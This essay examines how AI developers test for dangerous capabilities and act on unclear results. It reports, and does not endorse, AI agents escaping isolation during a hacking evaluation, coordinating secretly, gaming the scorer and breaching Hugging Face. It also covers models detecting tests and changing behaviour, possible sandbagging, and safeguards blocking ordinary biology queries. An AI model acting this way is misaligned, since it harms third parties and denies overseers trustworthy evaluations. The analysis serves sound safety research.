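Differences between a test and reality can make a finding of no danger either weaker or stronger evidence. A model tested without internet access might fail at something it could do for an attacker who provided that access, so its failure is weaker evidence. But AISI notes that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. A model that fails against them, even with good tools and plenty of computing power, is unlikely to succeed against a better-defended company. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated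 attack on one of these networks, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them.

Proxies are less direct in biology. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams use the model on demanding scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for new biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but doubted that the method would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. The exercise gives useful evidence about how much the model helps with science,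 but someone still has to judge what a score of 3 or 6 would mean for an actual weapon.

Proxy measures also need to be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of studies on AI evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored below a threshold because it was less capable or because of chance.

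### Working out what a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a clean result should reassure a developer. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing a test is

P(dangerous | clean) = P(clean | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(clean)

Here P(clean) is the overall chance of a clean result, counting both dangerous and safe models.

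Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would miss 40 of the dangerous models and pass 720 of the safe ones. Of the 760 models with clean results, 40 would be dangerous, so a clean result would lower the chance of danger from 20% to about 5%.

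| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| 50% | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| 10%, the same as the share of safe models it flags | 180 | 720 | 20% |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the chance that the model is dangerous. In the first row, a clean result lowers that chance to 5%, about a quarter of what it was. That is valuable, but whether 5% is low enough depends on how bad the harm would be and what further safeguards would cost.

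The share of safe models that the test wrongly flags matters very little here. If it fell from 10% to zero, the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result would still be almost 5%. The share of dangerous models that the test misses matters much more, and testers usually find out about a miss only when somebody later gets the ability out of the model. Before Project Naptime, testers could not tell from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% how far it understated the model's ability.

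The starting estimate matters as well. If experts thought there was a 2% chance that a model was dangerous, passing the same test would lower that chance to about 0.5%. If they thought the chance was 50%, passing would lower it to about 18%. So a test that was good enough for models well below the threshold can become inadequate as models approach it, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Models that recognise tests

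Models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, an ability developers call evaluation awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the International AI Safety Report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the firm Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

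In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they heeded warnings with their behavior in roughly similar situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), references to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57% to 84% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of the cases from real use.

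When models noticed a test, they heeded the warnings less often than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better. The researchers attribute this to models misjudging the test's purpose in many attempts. Some models took it for a check on whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in their material, so ignoring the warning seemed to be the right answer. Models succeeded in 23% of the attempts where they made this mistake, compared with 61% of those where they guessed the real purpose. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases and real cases matched only approximately.

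A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looks for this by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of its automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a significant choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

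A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. This fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison covered a single task.

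Anthropic has also tried weakening a model's internal sense of being tested. According to a system card passage quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*, this moderately increased misaligned behaviour. In that case, the ordinary test had made the model look somewhat better than it was.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of how a model tends to behave, while most thresholds in conditional policies concern what it can do. Recognising a capability test does not in itself spoil the result, because a model that tries its hardest at a hacking exercise should score about the same whether or not it recognises the test. But a model could underperform on purpose, because a person told it to or for reasons of its own. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report.

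The problem is most serious when a developer treats good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model can be trusted with important work. In the Bayes example, suppose half of the dangerous models the test would have caught now recognise the test and behave well. The test then catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result rises from about 5% to about 14%.

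Anthropic has built more realistic tests from records of actual work inside the company, but it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. OpenAI warns that models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. It therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

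### Making a clean result more convincing

A model may fail a weapons test because it refused to answer, so the testers don't learn what it could do if someone got around the refusals. Developers can remove this source of error by testing a version of the model that does not refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both with and without safety measures. In their small trial, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had similar knowledge of chemistry, answering 70% to 75% of the questions correctly. But when the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Both tests were needed to show that GPT-4o had the knowledge and that its safeguards were weak.

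A test that finds no danger is much stronger evidence if testers first fine-tuned the model carefully for the task that worries them, because few attackers can do the same without the weights. But fine-tuning requires examples. Testers have many examples of known software flaws and none of a kind of attack that no human has yet thought of.

Testers can also measure scores at several levels of computing and extrapolate. In AISI's hypothetical case, the rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million is just over 5 points per doubling. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would give about 35%. A developer could compare this higher estimate with its threshold, then add a safety buffer for methods nobody has tried. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, recommends larger buffers than Anthropic's first policy had, because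 even skilled testers cannot try every possible use. It is difficult to choose the size of the buffer, and one based on AISI's curve would not have covered the jump that Project Naptime produced.

The industry has a good argument that some clean results don't require a precise upper bound. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes comparing a new model with an older one that was safe without special safeguards. If the new model is consistently weaker, it is probably safe too. Testers can also look for a bottleneck, a step an attacker cannot skip, such as skilled laboratory work. If the model gives no real help with that step, its knowledge of the other steps matters much less.

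These arguments work well for models clearly behind the frontier, but they are less secure for the newest models, which have no stronger predecessor for comparison. Comparing models at a low token limit could also hide a new model's advantage, because newer models gain much more from extra computing. The bottleneck argument fails if the model finds a way around the step that experts thought essential.

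Outside testers can help by trying things that the developer did not. Barnett and Thiergart propose that these testers first test a model themselves, with the same access as the developer, and later review the developer's own results. In November 2026 the nonprofit Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

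In the Bayes example, if a second test also found no danger, the chance of danger would fall from about 5% to about 1%, provided the second test was as accurate as the first and its errors were independent. If it had the same blind spots, the chance would stay at about 5%. Outside testers who use the developer's own tasks, tools and token limits are likely to miss many of the abilities that the developer missed.

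## What happens when the test results are unclear?

A conditional policy depends on clear test results, but in biology, tests have often been inconclusive. In February 2026, after more than two years under its own policy, Anthropic reported that thresholds set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity".

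### When models pass the quick tests

Until about 2025, developers could cite low scores as evidence that a model was too weak to be dangerous. Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this argument was weakening. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

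Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high either.

Unclear test results are less of a problem in cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model break into a computer, as OpenAI did before it placed Astra at the Critical level. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, published in August 2026, argues that dangerous abilities in biology are harder to observe and measure, and that the threshold is less well defined.

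### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best way to find out whether a model helps people do laboratory work is to watch them do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

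The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models, but nobody received laboratory instructions. Participants had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

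The trial had five tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Success rate | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
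| All three core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the main result shows no benefit from AI. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

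Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and grew cells about six days sooner. The difference in how many people grew cells narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

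Someone who thinks the risk is low can accurately cite the trial's main result, and someone who is worried can just as accurately cite the progress through the steps. The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how much these models helped beginners. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner could not spot, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, so a more practised user might have got more help.

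The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The models were out of date by the time the results appeared on 18 February 2026. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available to participants about six weeks in, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Six more months passed before publication. Anthropic also says that an extensive laboratory trial it supported had ambiguous results, and that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A developer that waited for a trial like this before deciding on safeguards would already have replaced the model being tested.

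### Safeguards without a firm finding

Anthropic had to make this decision in May 2025, before the trial had begun. It said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards of its third safety level, ASL-3, but was applying them anyway. Its policy at the time required them if a model had reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but expected that a model might soon.

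The new safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights and limits on outgoing data that make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Nine months later, it still described the evidence as ambiguous. According to Williams and Freund, the February 2026 policy commits Anthropic to keeping at least this level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

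OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* treats it as High in biology, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company gave the same explanation for treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". By December, OpenAI was also planning as though new models could reach High in cybersecurity, according to a Bloomberg item, Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025).

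These decisions follow a precautionary rule, under which a developer adds stronger safeguards unless the evidence rules danger out. The original rule requires them only when the evidence shows danger, so the two rules differ only when the evidence is unclear. In that case, a developer following the original rule leaves the model without the stronger safeguards for as long as the doubt lasts, which in biology has been more than a year.

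The precautionary rule also gives developers a better reason to improve their tests. Under the original rule, a developer with weak tests may avoid adding safeguards because it never finds firm evidence of danger. It would need better tests under the precautionary rule to show that safeguards are unnecessary. The precautionary rule therefore comes closer to requiring developers to argue that a model is safe, but only for the dangers on their lists.

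"Ruled out" cannot mean certainty, because no test could provide that. How small the chance of danger must be depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. They are worth having if

P(dangerous) > cost of the safeguards / expected harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous

Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. Safeguards that reduced this loss by 80% would be worth $800 million. If they cost $40 million, they would be worth adding if the model had more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. If they cost $600 million, that chance would have to be above 75%. A developer can therefore reasonably add safeguards to a model that it thinks is probably harmless, but the argument for doing so weakens as they become more expensive.

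### What precaution costs when it is wrong

If the model is not dangerous, the safeguards still slow or block legitimate work. Biologists are affected most, because many of their questions resemble those a weapon maker would ask.

Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how broad such blocking can be. When its classifiers flagged a request as risky, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz estimated that the safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI development together affected about 5% of ordinary queries, and said the range of biology questions they caught was sometimes comically broad. Anthropic had designed the safeguards mainly to avoid missing dangerous requests, so they also caught many harmless ones.

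In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, through a verification programme for the life sciences. The programme helps an established laboratory more than a student or a small company that has not been through it.

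An anonymous biologist objects to this approach in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. The biologist argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and that similar restrictions on every future model could hold back the discovery of new treatments. The post offers little evidence of how much the restrictions have hindered research, but the worry is reasonable. Delaying a treatment can also lead to deaths, and those deaths should count against the restrictions.

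Mowshowitz replies that the realistic alternative was to have no Fable and use the older Opus for everything. That is a good defence if the unrestricted model was too dangerous to release. If it was not, the alternative was a Fable without the blocks, and the blocks made the model less useful to biologists for no benefit. The ambiguous test results make it hard to know whether the unrestricted model was too dangerous.

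Precaution accounts for only part of this burden. Anthropic found that Fable 5 met CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. It introduced protective measures for both. The June 2026 essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping both thresholds but adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model has removed for an attacker. A developer could then respond to partial evidence with partial measures, such as restricting help with one difficult laboratory step while still allowing help with the rest of biology.

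### Why unclear evidence persuades nobody else

Anthropic originally planned to add safeguards when one of its models reached an important threshold, and to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. The persuasion did not work well because Anthropic was itself unsure what the evidence showed, which weakened its case.

A company can reasonably pay for precautions because it suspects a danger. But it normally needs evidence that the danger exists before asking competitors to accept the same costs or a government to impose them on everyone. "We can no longer rule it out" partly reflects the limits of the tests, and a competitor can reply that its own tests were inconclusive too. Critics may also suspect the company of exaggerating the danger to make its product look impressive or to burden its rivals.

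Precautions have spread to some extent without proof that models are dangerous. Anthropic notes that some other companies have adopted classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent as a model for the industry. But classifiers are fairly cheap, and Anthropic says the measures it once envisaged for higher safety levels might be impossible without help from others. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. The measures that most need collective action are therefore the hardest to justify when test results are ambiguous.

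### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

The company that judges whether its model has crossed a threshold must also bear the consequences of that judgment. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare the thresholds crossed, which could have misled outsiders about the risk. Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing the policy.

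This incentive can affect decisions even when everyone is honest. When the evidence is unclear, people have to decide how much weight to give each result, and they are likely to question a conclusion more closely if it would stop a product launch than if it would let the launch go ahead. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision shows that a company can still choose caution, but Anthropic found the burden of those safeguards acceptable. The people judging the evidence would be under far more pressure if the same doubt arose about a threshold that required a pause.

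Anthropic's November 2026 decision on Mythos 5.2 and new biological weapons shows how much room there is for judgement. The CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy such a weapon. In the exercise behind the decision, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria and 14 of 16 working on a problem about rare earths thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and relied on research papers that were only loosely relevant. These results suggest that the model greatly speeds up expert work but cannot yet replace an expert's judgement.

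Mowshowitz accepted the decision but wanted to know what higher score would have changed it. Without a score fixed in advance, a company can find each new model only a little better than the last and never have to stop. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had already called its June decision on the same threshold much less clear than earlier ones, and its models have improved since. Mowshowitz fears the tests would miss a sudden advance, which could come if somebody found a way around the errors that now hold the models back.

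Outsiders have few ways to check these judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found in September 2026 that the decision on the previous model depended mainly on exercises run by people, which are slow and hard for others to repeat. The reviewers knew of no automated test for this threshold newer than one from May.

A dispute over whether Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research shows the incentive problem more clearly. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it said it did not believe that using the model internally sped up its research that much. Mowshowitz objected that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, although for a newer internal model. The 95% interval Mowshowitz cites, from 1.62 to 2.28, includes a doubling, so the evidence could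 not rule out that Anthropic had reached the threshold.

The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on the progress it expected from future models, as its policy allows, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. So the incentive did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met. But by then the declaration committed the company to much less than it would have under the old policy, because the February revision requires it only to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Anthropic also had a reason to be candid in the filing that it did not have in a system card, since investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing.

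## Can harm come before the test, or before the safeguards are ready?

A capability test can only prevent harm that would happen after it. Many safeguards in conditional policies are required when a developer wants to release a model. By then the model has been trained and tested, and the developer's staff may already be using it. After release, users connect it to new tools and the developer keeps improving it.

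| Stage | How harm could occur | Does a test before release protect people? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model practising with tools breaks into other systems, or someone steals its weights | No, unless the developer also runs tests during training |
| Testing | A model attacks real systems while its safeguards are switched off | No, because the harm occurs during the test itself |
| Internal deployment | A model sabotages the developer's work, or an employee misuses it | Only if the test comes before staff start using the model |
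| Release | A criminal uses the model to attack a company or make a weapon | Yes, if the test detects the ability and the safeguards work |
| Later upgrades | New tools or further training give the model an ability it did not show in the test | Only if the developer allowed for the gain or tests again |

A test before release comes early enough to guard against misuse by outsiders, as long as nobody steals the weights first. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a thorough test could catch even an ability that appears suddenly, in time for the developer to add safeguards or decide not to release the model.

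The timing problem is much worse with a misaligned model, which could do damage during training or internal use. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that gets past the company's security and copies its weights to an unmonitored server. In its account of Astra, OpenAI also warns that a model with advanced hacking abilities could cause harm without any malicious user, both during internal development and after release.

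Policies have weaker rules for these earlier stages. OpenAI requires its full safeguards during development only for a Critical model. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Anthropic can therefore use the model internally before it publishes the analysis.

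### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI had never intended to release this research model.

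In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without all the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through a task, were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

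Agents that were stuck on difficult tasks got around both restrictions. They improvised a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. The agents then searched outside services for the solutions. They took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and moved on to Hugging Face. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

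Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models.

Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents were involved, according to Greenblatt's summary. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system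 accept the results.

Most of this effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, did nothing for the agents' scores. Some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that a correct answer would count only if they had found it in the intended way, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Some agents recognised that the activity was unauthorised and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others had doubts but carried on after another agent told them to.

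OpenAI already had monitors that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. In August, OpenAI explained that it had focused this monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It had considered these the riskiest kinds of work because they can combine an advanced model with tools and access to sensitive systems. A hacking test without the usual safeguards has some of the same features, but OpenAI had expected the test's isolated environment to contain the models.

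OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have done during the incident, since OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from it. But even an alarm a day later would have come before the breach.

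There were also earlier signs. An agent left the first message for others during a training run on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand how serious it was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, but OpenAI then resumed testing, and the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before one of OpenAI's security alerts led it to investigate.

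OpenAI's capability thresholds gave little protection here. OpenAI was running the test partly to decide which safeguards its models would need on release, and it had not yet placed any model at the Critical level. It built a test for this behaviour only after the incident. The new test gave agents the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

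OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products at this stage, so the incident does not show that they were ineffective. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in those products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and supporting software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym.

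### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during these runs, with the first cases in April. The two organisations Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

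The tests took place in an environment run by an outside firm, Irregular, without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses in its public products. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real but persuaded itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

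Anthropic therefore regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair when they are compared with OpenAI's incident, since Anthropic's models did not have to escape from anything, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept going. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named recklessness and motivated reasoning as problems. The company admitted that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

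On 4 August, AISI reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Two days later, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Meta promised a full account once it finished investigating.

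Testers cannot easily avoid the danger of running a model without all its safeguards, because a fully safeguarded model may refuse the task, and the test would then not show what it can do. Anthropic accepts that such tests are safe only if the environment contains the model. But testers may not know how strong the containment has to be until they have measured the model's abilities.

### Do lesser abilities appear first?

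A safety buffer is meant to give developers time to strengthen their safeguards before a model gains a dangerous ability. They look for a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear first, and start the work when they find one. For example, a model might be able to break into poorly defended networks some months before it can break into well-defended ones. A developer that acts when the model can carry out the easier attack could use those months to improve its security.

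Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumes the precursor exists in a form testers can measure, and that testers will find it before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart describe three possible outcomes.

In the intended case, the gap between the two abilities is wide. A test detects the precursor, the developer keeps testing as the model improves, and the safeguards are ready in time.

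In another case, the precursor does come first, but the dangerous ability appears before the next test. Suppose a developer tests every six months. The precursor appears one month after a test, and the dangerous ability three months after that. The next test finds both, two months after the dangerous ability appeared. More frequent testing would help, but the developer might still not have enough time to build the safeguards.

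In the worst case, both abilities appear together and the developer gets no warning, however often it tests. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this could happen if both depend on a third factor. For example, a model might fail at easy and hard attacks alike because it loses track of long tasks. A new training method that fixed this could give it both abilities at once. Better elicitation can have a similar effect without any change to the model, as Project Naptime showed with GPT-4 Turbo.

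The recent history of cybersecurity is fairly close to the intended case. In February 2026, OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High, and on 7 August it determined that Astra might be Critical. That gave it about six months' notice, which it used to strengthen its safeguards with each release. But the Hugging Face incident happened during those six months, so the Critical threshold was too high to mark the point where serious harm became possible.

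In other areas, developers may not know which precursor to look for. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, tracks its models' progress by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset, and GPT-4, which could reason usefully in writing, scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody could have known beforehand which scores would bring these abilities.

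Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Such abilities may still have precursors. A developer can use a general measure of progress to tell that something new is likely, but needs a test of some more specific ability to know which safeguards to prepare.

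### How large must a buffer be?

The size of the buffer depends on how quickly models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. In its policy, Anthropic uses example figures to illustrate the speed of progress. If developers use 3 times as much computing each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the "effective scale" of their models grows 9-fold. If the pace of progress doubles, a single year brings two years' worth of growth, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

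Suppose a developer tests its models every time effective scale has grown 4-fold. If scale grows by a factor of g each year, the time between tests is

months between tests = 12 × ln(4) / ln(g)

If effective scale grows by a factor of g each year, a safeguard that takes T years to build needs a buffer of g^T, because scale will grow by that much during that time.

| | Scale grows 9-fold a year | Scale grows 81-fold a year |
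|---|---|---|
| Time between tests | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Buffer for a safeguard that takes six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Buffer for a safeguard that takes a year | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| The same, if the precursor appears just after a test | 36-fold | 324-fold |

The last row allows for the wait before the next test. If the precursor appears right after a test, scale grows by up to another factor of four before the developer finds it, so the buffer has to be four times as large.

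If the pace of progress doubles, testers can keep up by testing twice as often, but the buffer needed to cover a safeguard that takes a year to finish grows from 9-fold to 81-fold. A developer that chose a 9-fold buffer at the slower pace would then have only six months to finish that safeguard. Slow tests also use up the buffer. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took about eight months from its first sessions to publication, during which scale would grow about 4-fold at the slower pace and 19-fold at the faster one.

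A developer can use a smaller buffer if it starts work on safeguards before a test gives a warning, as Anthropic did with its level 3 safeguards. It can also stop scaling up its models as soon as it finds the precursor. The buffer then needs to cover only the 4-fold growth between tests, however long the safeguards take. Pausing is the best answer defenders of conditional policies have to the calculation, and it is why the original policies included a commitment to pause. However, a pause cannot help if the dangerous ability arrives with its precursor, and a developer with a small buffer would have to be willing to stop for many months.

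Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the same measure as log-perplexity. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

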